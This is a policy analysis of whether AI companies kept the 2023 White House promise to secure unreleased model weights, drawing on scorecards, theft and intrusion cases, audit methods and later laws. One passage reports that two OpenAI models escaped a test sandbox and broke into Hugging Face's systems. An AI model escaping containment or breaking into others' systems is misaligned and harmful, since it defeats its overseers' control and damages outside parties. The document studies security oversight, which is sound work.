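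Another change between the versions points to the same conclusion. Each version lists the indicators that three or fewer companies met. The longer version's list includes two of the weight-security indicators, on insiders and access, but the list in the proceedings includes only the one on insiders. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had met the access indicator on evidence, so adding Palantir makes four companies and takes it off the list. But Palantir's overall score in the proceedings is still 36.7%, or 11 of the 30 indicators. With the three default marks, it would be 14 of 30, or 46.7%. The default marks were evidently included in some calculations and not others.

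The 16.7% figure is better because the scorecard is supposed to measure published evidence, and no published evidence supports Palantir's marks. One could also argue for leaving Palantir out because the commitment hardly applies to it, which would make the average eight out of 45, or 17.8%.

### What a zero means

IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all scored zero, although they sell security products or services to other companies. Wang and colleagues found that IBM offered clients services relevant to all three weight-security tests, but had not clearly disclosed that it used the same practices when training its own Granite models. The scorers made similar comments about Nvidia's security services and Salesforce's insider-threat detection. It would be odd if these companies left their own models unprotected, and their zeros show only that the scorers found no publication in which they described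 such protections.

The scoring also rewards disclosure more than strong security, so a company that describes ordinary defenses on its website could score higher than one that keeps excellent defenses secret.

The authors acknowledge much of this, including that companies may keep quiet for security reasons. But they think it is fair to judge such prominent public promises on public evidence, especially since the companies have spoken in favor of transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security tests, so other companies could probably disclose more without making their weights less safe.

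This last argument is persuasive for the small amount of information the tests require. A thief learns almost nothing from being told that Anthropic has an insider risk program, and Microsoft earned its cybersecurity mark with very little detail. The argument is weaker for details that might help an intruder, such as what triggers an alarm, but a company could pass without revealing them. A zero is therefore weak evidence about a company's security, but much better evidence that the company made little effort to show it was keeping the promise.

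#### Scoring released models

The promise mainly concerns unreleased models, but Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, the most prominent or capable model it had at the end of 2024. They justified this partly by noting that the White House texts mention flagship models, but the texts use those models only as the baseline that a new model has to exceed.

A better practical reason is that outsiders can't score the protection of a model they don't know exists, and companies usually describe security controls that cover many models at once. For example, the scorers assigned Microsoft's marks to Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, but based them on a statement Microsoft had published in October 2023, so they were judging the company's general practice.

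The method works less well for open-weight developers. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI had already published the weights of the models on which they were scored, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5. The promise still applied to their next models, but searching for security practices around Llama 3.3 is a poor way to find out whether Meta was protecting its unreleased weights. The four companies account for 12 of the 40 marks that no company earned on evidence.

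#### Companies that barely train models

The scorers gave Palantir default marks to try to account for companies to which the promise hardly applies. They didn't do the same for Scale AI, which is best known for supplying training data and testing other developers' models. Instead, they scored it on Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning, and gave it zero on protecting weights because they found no relevant evidence.

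Scoring was much more generous for the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. Companies whose flagship models produced neither automatically received full marks, which helped make it the highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2%. If Scale AI and Palantir had both received default marks for weight security, its average would have been 14 of 48, or 29.2%, still the lowest of the eight. Adding the five doubtful marks discussed above would raise it to 39.6%, and it would no longer be last, although a fair comparison would have to resolve doubtful cases under the other commitments just as generously.

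The paper acknowledges this mismatch, but its scores still reflect it. The 17% average therefore combines companies that had valuable secrets and said little about them with companies that may have had few such secrets to protect.

#### Evidence that came too late

Apple had only five months between signing and the scorecard's cutoff at the end of 2024. The scorers considered its Private Cloud Compute, a system for processing users' AI requests privately, but found that it did not address weight security.

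The cutoff also excluded two of the more informative disclosures. Inflection's January 2025 replies would probably have earned the company the cybersecurity and access marks. The May 2025 report on two-party control should have earned Anthropic the access mark and a full score. The scorecard is best read as a record of what companies had published by the cutoff date.

### Why the same promise earned "Good"

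All eight marks earned on evidence went to five of the six companies that had answered MIT Technology Review. Meta, the sixth, earned none. Together, the six met eight of a possible 18 tests, or 44%. The other ten companies (Inflection, the eight September signatories and Apple) had no marks except those Palantir received by default. Including these ten companies lowers the average to 17%.

The table below compares the two groups using scores from the longer version of the paper. The figures for the six companies are recalculated from their individual scores, and both columns exclude Palantir's default marks on weights.

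| Commitment | All 16 signatories | The six companies that answered the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 35% | 67% |
| Sharing information about risks | 50% | 83% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 44% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% | 75% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 64% | 81% |
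| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |

The choice of companies explains much of the low average but not the low rank, because weight security is last in both columns. Among the six companies, however, it is last by only one test. They met eight of the 18 tests on weights and nine of the 18 on society's greatest challenges.

The two reviews also used different evidence. The magazine relied on replies that companies wrote for its review, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published themselves. Anthropic told the magazine that it controlled who could reach its models and weights, which is what the access test covers, but the scorers could not use a reply that appeared only in the press. The same company could therefore get credit for controlling access in the magazine's July 2024 review but not in the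 later scorecard, which used evidence up to December.

The two assessments also required different amounts of evidence. The magazine needed only some extra measure from each company, and five of the six would meet that standard on the scorecard's evidence. None would pass if a company had to demonstrate all three practices. "Good" and 44% are therefore not far apart as descriptions of these six companies.

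Both reviews offer little evidence that companies had programs to detect insider threats, and this matters more than the difference between their verdicts. The magazine's article described no such program, and Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic with one.

Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with the magazine's and were mainly deeper and more specific. Their summary of the magazine's article mentions weaker evidence on information sharing, vulnerability reporting and public reports, but not the magazine's "Good" rating for weight security.

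The scorecard is the better guide to the duties the companies accepted, because it assesses three of those duties separately and gives reasons for each mark. Neither review tested any company's defenses, so neither shows whose weights would be hardest to steal.

### A broader index in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but covers a much wider subject. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. A panel of experts graded companies from A+ to F in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index covered nine companies and used 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

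None of the six areas is devoted to the security of weights. A company's overall grade also reflects things like the harm its products already cause and its plans for extreme risks, so Anthropic's C+ is not a grade for how well it guards its models. A company's performance could vary widely between areas. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, while the best for "existential safety", which concerns catastrophic risks from very advanced AI, was a D+.

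The index also uses a different scale from the scorecard. Letter grades let experts distinguish weak practices from strong ones, which a yes-or-no indicator can't do, but they depend more on the experts' judgment. The index covers a different set of companies too, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which never signed the White House commitments and all received an F.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company could abandon a promise to pause while improving its record on protecting weights. Anthropic's record fits that pattern, since its reported controls on access to weights became more specific after the scorecard's cutoff.

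## What do break-ins, thefts and insiders' testimony show?

The evidence in this section comes from court cases, a government inquiry, press reports and former employees, not from what the signatories chose to publish. It can show that a particular control failed, but it is weaker evidence that a company broke its promise, because a company can spend heavily on security, as the commitment's heading requires, and still lose something. The six cases below are also an imperfect test of the promise, because three began before the first companies signed and only one, the testimony of former OpenAI engineer William Saunders, is mainly about access to models.

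| Case | When it happened | What someone took or could reach | Were weights involved? | Duty it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | Employees' discussions of the company's technology | No, according to press accounts | Secure environment |
| Saunders's testimony about OpenAI | Undated; he testified in September 2024 | GPT-4 and other advanced models | Exposed, but he described no theft | Limited access |
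| Linwei Ding at Google | May 2022 to December 2023 | More than 2,000 pages, including secrets about chips and networking | Not in the reported descriptions | Insider-threat detection |
| Intrusion into Microsoft's email service | May and June 2023 | US officials' emails | Not in the reported findings | Investment in security |
| Recording device at OpenAI | September and October 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | No sign of it, according to OpenAI | Insider-threat detection |
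| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Reported in October 2026 | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages | No, according to Anthropic | Secure environment |

### Access to OpenAI's models

A few months before OpenAI signed the promise, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems. The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carried a New York Times report. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the break-in in April 2023, but the public didn't learn about it until the Times reported it in July 2024.

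OpenAI had not told the FBI either. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company saw no threat to national security because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be one person with no known link to a foreign government. The White House commitments would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in even if it had already signed them.

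The hacker's failure to reach the models is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that breaking into OpenAI's messaging did not automatically give access to its weights. But the discussions may have been useful to a competitor, and the promise doesn't cover that kind of knowledge.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Fortune (2024) also connects the memo to the break-in. OpenAI later fired him. The company told the New York Times that his concerns were not the reason, that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the break-in before he joined. The memo shows that he warned the board, but it does not show how many people could copy the weights.

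In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 17, 2024, Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security. He said that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

If that is right, OpenAI's official list of people with access mattered much less than it seemed to. A company might authorize only 20 people whose jobs require access, but if several hundred others can bypass the control, the weights are about as exposed as if all of them had permission.

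Saunders's testimony doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its promise. He worked there both before and after the signing, and "long periods" could refer to either time. The promise didn't cover GPT-4, the only model he named, because it was on the July 2023 list of models already released. "Most advanced AI systems" could include later models that the promise did cover, but he didn't name any. He was also only one witness, who had resigned because he had lost faith in the company's decisions and who wanted regulation. But he had worked inside OpenAI, which none of the outside reviewers had.

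His account is also relevant to the mark that Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI for restricting access, which they based on OpenAI's description of AccessManager. OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerabilities by the time it published that description. But a reviewer who reads only that a control exists can't tell whether an engineer could bypass it, so OpenAI could have received the mark whether or not it had fixed the vulnerabilities.

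According to TechTarget, Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say they are improving", but that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. He thought the same pressure to launch products quickly affected the whole industry. OpenAI reportedly tightened access in 2025, which is consistent with his criticism, but a company would ordinarily do this as its models became more valuable.

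### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made its AI chips more efficient. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's systems, and prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In December 2023, five months after Google made its White House promise, he downloaded the material to his own computer, and he resigned shortly afterward.

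The government arrested the former Google engineer in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). By the time of the trial he faced 14 counts, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on all of them, seven for economic espionage and seven for theft of trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The department called it the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

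On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, far less than the maximum of 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

The stolen secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, graphics processors and networking hardware, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). They could help someone build a computing center for training large models, but would not give them a finished model.

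The case is still closely relevant to the promise, which required an insider-threat program "consistent with" the protection of a company's most valuable trade secrets. The jury found that the documents Ding took were trade secrets, and he kept taking them for almost a year. If Google had protected its weights the same way as its chip designs, it could have met that part of the promise and still lost weights to an employee.

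The comparison has limits. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, far more data than two thousand pages of documents, so Google would have had a much better chance of noticing someone copy the weights. Most of the copying also took place before Google signed. Google said it had strict safeguards against such thefts and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement after its own investigation. That response was creditable, but it came after Ding had obtained the documents.

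#### The recorder behind the television

OpenAI seems to have moved much faster in 2026. On September 30, a company team that searches offices for listening devices found a recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes it as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99.

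OpenAI used its own models to study the listening device and work out who had planted it, then went to the FBI. On October 9, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that cameras had recorded him near the conference room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, and on October 5 the camera allegedly recorded him going in and looking behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

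None of this has led to a conviction, and the only charge is intercepting oral communications. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and his trial was due to start in January 2027, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*. His lawyer wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets, and no evidence that he acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. On November 24 the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors objected that their investigation wasn't over, and in December they asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal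 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The company's security team couldn't read the recorder's memory card because the contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what conversations, if any, the device captured.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence of an insider-threat program at OpenAI in documents from before 2025. The arrest suggests that the company had at least parts of one by 2026, since it employed people to search for surveillance devices and could trace one to an employee within days. The case is only partial evidence about the promise, because it doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice that an engineer had started to copy a model.

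The October 5 visit is harder to judge. Forlini describes it as a continued breakdown in security, because the engineer got back into the room five days after the discovery. But OpenAI had put a camera there and was coordinating with the FBI on when to fire him. TechSpot reports that the company disabled his access gradually. OpenAI may have let him keep moving around the building so that investigators could collect evidence.

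### Break-ins at Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's case is the only one of the six that bears directly on the promise to "invest". In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into online mailboxes that Microsoft ran for government agencies and other customers. They had a stolen signing key from 2016, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. Microsoft's services use such keys to confirm that a user has logged in, so anyone who has one can forge that confirmation. This key worked for both consumer and business accounts.

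The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to examine major cyberattacks, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul (Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The hackers had breached 22 organizations and targeted hundreds of people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The board also criticized corporate practices that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management" (Claims Journal, 2024).

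The board's findings weaken Microsoft's October 2023 account of how it protected weights, which relied mostly on the general security of its AI systems and cloud. Only months earlier, that security had failed to protect a key that opened other people's mailboxes. OpenAI was developing its new models on Microsoft's cloud, so the weakness could have mattered to more than one signatory. The findings don't prove that Microsoft broke its promise, because the hacking took place before Microsoft signed and the board was examining the company's security in general, not its spending on weights.

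Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. By then Microsoft had expanded its Secure Future Initiative. The company had neglected security investment before the promise and may therefore have increased it afterwards, but the intrusion and the board's criticism are a more obvious cause than the White House commitments.

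The security startup Cathedral carried out the 2026 intrusion at Anthropic. Its founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's defunct cost-cutting office. Cathedral used AI agents, which took under 12 hours to get in through flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The Peruvian news site Crónica Viva, in *EEUU* (2026), relayed these details from the Washington Post.

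Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said they had not compromised model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

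If Anthropic's account is correct, the weights stayed safe when someone broke into its ordinary business systems, as its controls are designed to ensure. But the reports don't establish that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so the incident may not have tested the barrier around them. An attacker with more time might have used the internal messages to learn who works with the models and who approves their access requests. Two-party control depends on those people recognizing a false request. Cathedral is a small startup, and an intelligence service would probably have more patience and better tools.

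#### A model that left its test environment

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raises a different problem with the promise's "secure environment". OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped from a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain. In a second letter, on September 2, he called its reply insufficient and said it showed significant errors by OpenAI and in the outside software it relied on, including "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Casar, 2026).

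The models' actions reached the internet, but that does not mean their weights did. A developer usually keeps the weights on one set of machines and lets the model run programs on another, called the sandbox. The escape still matters for weight security because if a model can get out through an unknown flaw in the sandbox, a human attacker might use the same flaw to get in. The promise concerns unreleased models, and OpenAI was working with one when its containment failed.

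### Would a theft of weights come to light?

None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of a signatory's unreleased weights. The companies may have defended the weights well, but a theft may also have gone unnoticed, or a company may have noticed one and not disclosed it.

Several of the cases make it plausible that a theft of weights could go undetected or unreported. The State Department, a customer, detected the intrusion into Microsoft's email service and notified the company. Ding kept taking Google's documents for nearly a year. OpenAI knew about the 2023 break-in for at least 15 months before the public did, and decided for itself that the matter wasn't serious enough to report. A theft of weights might also leave little trace, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

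Some evidence is more favorable to the companies. The size of the weights helps defenders, and companies may also have become better at detecting intruders. OpenAI found the recorder within days, and Anthropic says it noticed part of Cathedral's activity without being told.

Whether the public learns of a theft also depends on the thief's motives. The LLaMA leak became public because someone posted the files on a message board. A criminal might reveal a theft by demanding a ransom or offering the weights for sale. An intelligence service would have good reason to say nothing and run the model on its own machines, so the public is least likely to hear about the thefts that most worried officials in 2023.

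## Why could outsiders not check whether the promise was kept?

The promise didn't require companies to show anyone how they protected their weights. Even an outsider who had seen all the protections might not have been able to judge whether a company had kept the promise, because the text doesn't specify how strong they had to be. Companies also had a legitimate reason to disclose little, since details of a defense can help an attacker.

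### No duty to report and no pass mark

Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and cannot do, required companies to publish anything. Outsiders therefore depended on what each company chose to tell them about how it protected its weights.

A duty to report would have helped less than one might expect, because many signatories described their security when asked, but several said little about weights. Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some companies' claims to have fulfilled other commitments. Salesforce, for example, reported that it encouraged outsiders to find vulnerabilities, but it was applying its own standard and didn't specify that its reward program covered its AI systems.

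The promise on weights raises the same problem, because "invest", "robust" and "appropriately secure" set no threshold. An inspector with unlimited access could count everyone able to copy a company's weights and still not know whether the company had kept its promise.

This problem is fairly easy to fix in principle. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, with technical details in an appendix if necessary. For example, a company could promise to reach RAND's SL3 by a certain date, which an auditor could test.

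Some outsiders use RAND's scale to estimate how secure the companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. But a single estimate for the whole group can't show whether any one signatory kept its promise. It also implies more protection against insiders than Anthropic claims, since Anthropic doesn't say its ASL-3 standard stops employees who have access to the weights.

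### The case for secrecy

A company that describes its defenses in detail helps attackers get past them. Attackers can choose among many routes to the weights, and every disclosure lets them rule some out. If a company revealed how much outgoing data triggers an alarm, a thief could copy the file just slowly enough to avoid it. If it named the team that approves access, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to bribe. If it revealed enough about its decoy files for intruders to tell them from real ones, the decoys would stop working.

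The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the measures in RAND's 2024 scale that have no detailed technical standard yet. One is to designate details of the weight-security system as sensitive. A signatory that published almost nothing may therefore have been following good security practice.

Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a company has a security measure can be risky. A company that admitted it had no insider-threat program would be telling intelligence services that they could more easily place an agent on its staff. If every company with a good program announced it, outsiders could infer that the silent companies lacked one. Companies may also need permission to publish some information, such as what they have shared with governments or with one another.

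A company can disclose that a control exists, or what an auditor concluded about it, without explaining how it works. Anthropic, for example, states that two-party controls protect its models but doesn't say who approves requests. A thief who learns that a second person must approve access still has to find that person and deceive them. Anthropic also says that independent assessors evaluate its security measures and that it makes the resulting attestations available online.

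This reply works well for companies with strong defenses but less well for those with weak ones, whose honest answers would point attackers to the gap. Mitch and colleagues outline a possible government regime that would solve most of this problem. A developer that failed an audit would first get time to fix the flaw, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, suspend some of its operations or name it publicly. The regulator would also publish an annual report on common weaknesses without identifying the companies.

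Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep details from the public, but not from everyone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. The White House could have asked the signatories to share details of how they protected their weights under similar terms.

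### What would the companies have done anyway?

Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, asked whether the companies would have protected their weights without the promise, since weights are already their most valuable property. Outsiders cannot tell, because there is no public record of how many people could access each company's weights in July 2023. A company with tight controls in 2025 may have had them for years, or may have added them because of the promise or because its models had become more valuable.

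Without a baseline from before the promise, nobody can show that it made any weights safer. This matters more for judging the White House than for judging the companies, because the text doesn't require new restrictions. A signatory that had always restricted access could keep its promise by carrying on as before.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. Each company could easily have recorded a baseline in 2023 by counting the people with access to its unreleased weights on the day it signed and giving the figure to an auditor in confidence. An auditor might still be able to reconstruct part of that baseline from old permission records and security budgets, if the companies have kept them. Comparing the signatories with developers that never signed would be less reliable, because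 those developers also had a commercial reason to guard their weights.

Outsiders also can't judge the companies by results, since an undetected theft looks the same as no theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think there are probably many similar cases that are not publicly known. They infer this from what is known about the companies' security and from how hard it is to stop sophisticated attackers, so it isn't evidence of any particular theft. Counting known incidents could also be misleading, because a company that gets better at detecting intruders will have more to report.

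### What each kind of check can establish

Published statements are the easiest evidence for companies to provide, but experience in other industries suggests that they are not enough. Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security rules in fields such as health care, nuclear power and defense. The health department at first relied mainly on organizations' own assessments of how they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of these organizations, it found widespread noncompliance. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they weren't consistently using the required controls. Some of the failings were basic, such as a lack of multifactor authentication.

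Those contractors had to follow written standards and could lose government business. Neither was true of the AI companies under the White House promise, so there is even less reason to accept their statements as proof that they kept it.

**Security certifications** add an outside examiner, but they assess a company's information security in general, not specifically its protection of model weights. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and another also covers how well they worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for information security management systems, an accredited body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with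 them and keeps its management system up to date.

In both cases the company largely decides which systems the examination covers. Its customers mostly want to know whether their own data is safe, so it might include its online service but leave out the machines it uses to train new models. Outsiders would then learn nothing about unreleased weights from the certificate, even though it was genuine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may secure its public product well but leave its training systems or stored weights comparatively exposed.

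The standards also leave out some protections for weights. Mitch and colleagues searched five sets of security guidance, including the ISO catalog that explains the controls used with ISO 27001, for the 126 measures in RAND's levels SL2 to SL4. They found no explicit standard for several of the measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and staging attempts to steal them. A company could follow everything in the ISO catalog without testing whether someone could steal its weights.

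Certification can also miss ordinary weaknesses. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious problems sometimes got certificates.

**An independent audit** could test a company against a named level on RAND's scale, which measures the strength of its defenses. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how thoroughly the auditor checked those defenses. An audit could therefore rank high on the second scale even if it found that the company's security was poor.

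| Audit level | What the auditor does | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spends a few weeks or months on one system and relies heavily on the company's statements | Differences between the company's documents and its actual practice |
| 2 | Spends months gathering direct evidence and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sampled areas, and deliberate concealment |
| 3 | Works with the company for years and can examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
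| 4 | Continuously verifies the company's systems, hardware and governance, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Level 2 is the lowest level that would be much use for checking the promise on weights, because a level 1 auditor would mostly repeat what the company had said. In January 2026, the proposal described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time. It also found that outside assessments of AI companies concentrated on what their models could do and paid comparatively little attention to how the companies managed risk. Outsiders had seldom examined how the companies guarded their models.

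A company could also set up its own audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines what such a team should cover, whether to hire outsiders, how often to audit and how much sensitive information to share. Auditing internally would let the company reveal less to outsiders, but the public would again have to rely on the company's word.

Real thefts can go unnoticed, but in a simulated attack the testers know exactly what they took, so the company can compare that with what its alarms detected. If the testers reach the weights, they prove that at least one route was open. Their failure would be weaker evidence that the weights are secure, because a stronger attacker might still get in.

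**Confidential government inspection** could combine an audit with a simulated attack. Officials may also know from classified sources how foreign spies operate. Mitch and colleagues suggest using testers from the NSA or CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, who already offer free services to defense contractors. But inspections require enough staff. For example, the health department's investigative staff for patient records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The public would also learn only what officials chose to release.

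### An example: who can reach the weights?

The duty to limit access shows how much these methods differ. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is unusually frank for a published statement. It acknowledges that many people have access to the weights because training a large model takes many teams. It also describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access and how each person uses it, looking for unusual behavior and for access it could revoke.

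This is more informative than Google's 2023 progress report, and it describes the kind of monitoring that Wang and colleagues couldn't find in Google's earlier publications. But readers still can't tell how many people "many" refers to, or how much access the team has taken away.

A company might approve 40 researchers to use its weights without its managers noticing that another 300 engineers, who manage the servers, could also copy the file. Those engineers don't need that access for their jobs.

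| Method | Evidence about access | Would it reveal the 300 engineers? | Who would see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statement | An assurance that only people who need the weights can reach them | No, and the company may sincerely believe the assurance | Everyone |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Records of how managers approve access and remove it when people leave | Only if the examination covers these servers and the examiner checks the engineers' accounts | The examiner, and often customers under a confidentiality agreement |
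| Independent audit against SL3 | Permissions on every server, access logs, and interviews about why people need access | Probably, if the auditor looks beyond the official list | The auditor and the company's board, with a summary for the public |
| Simulated attack | An attempt to copy a harmless test file from an ordinary engineer's account | It could show that one engineer can do it, but not how many | The testers and the company |
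| Government inspection | The same evidence as an audit, and possibly intelligence about attempts to recruit employees | Probably | Officials and the company |

An audit combined with a simulated attack would give the best evidence of whether a company kept the promise. The auditor could count the people with access to the weights, and the testers could check whether anyone else could get in. Together, they could have tested Saunders's account of OpenAI's access controls.

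Neither method could determine whether 40 was the right number of researchers, because the promise leaves that to each company.

### Cost, and the risk of letting auditors in

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These audits may also cover matters such as misuse and harmful model behavior, so a check on weights alone might cost less. A million dollars is a little over 1% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so cost is a weak reason for OpenAI or Google to refuse an audit, though a stronger one for a small company. If audits are voluntary, the companies that pay for them may also be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

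The danger to secrets is more serious. Every auditor is another person a spy could bribe, and a report on a company's weaknesses would itself be worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the company. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shortened one. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, has published a matrix for weighing outsiders' access to models against the risks. An audit of weight security can also avoid the greatest danger, because the auditor needs to see the permissions and logs but not a copy of the weights.

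Auditors may also be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where financial auditors failed to prevent disaster, and want auditors at the higher levels to be paid by someone else. Even an honest audit can soon go out of date, since a company can give a hundred more people access the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that findings expire when the conditions behind them change.

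Hardware may eventually reduce the need to trust auditors. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running an auditor's tests inside a sealed part of a computer, which then issues a signed record of the results. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the weights, but the weights stay confidential. The method is for safety tests, so it could prove which model the auditor tested but not whether someone had stolen a copy. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities includes an idea closer to the promise, which is to combine approval by several people with cryptographic proof when anyone seeks access to weights.

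Checking would be hardest between rival countries, because the inspector might be the party that wants to steal the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in only a few data centers, so that another party can monitor how the model is used. That party would also need to verify that the weights were safe from insiders. The paper recommends starting this security work early, since protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

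## Is the promise still in force, and has law taken its place?

The companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Since then, the US federal government, California, New York and the European Union have all made rules about protecting model weights. The federal rule is no longer in force, and New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

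The table below compares the four. The entries on the two state laws follow the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026). The thresholds are given as the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Rule | Duty on weights | Who must comply | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
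|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report who holds the weights and how the company protects them | Companies training, or planning to train, models above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | A $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
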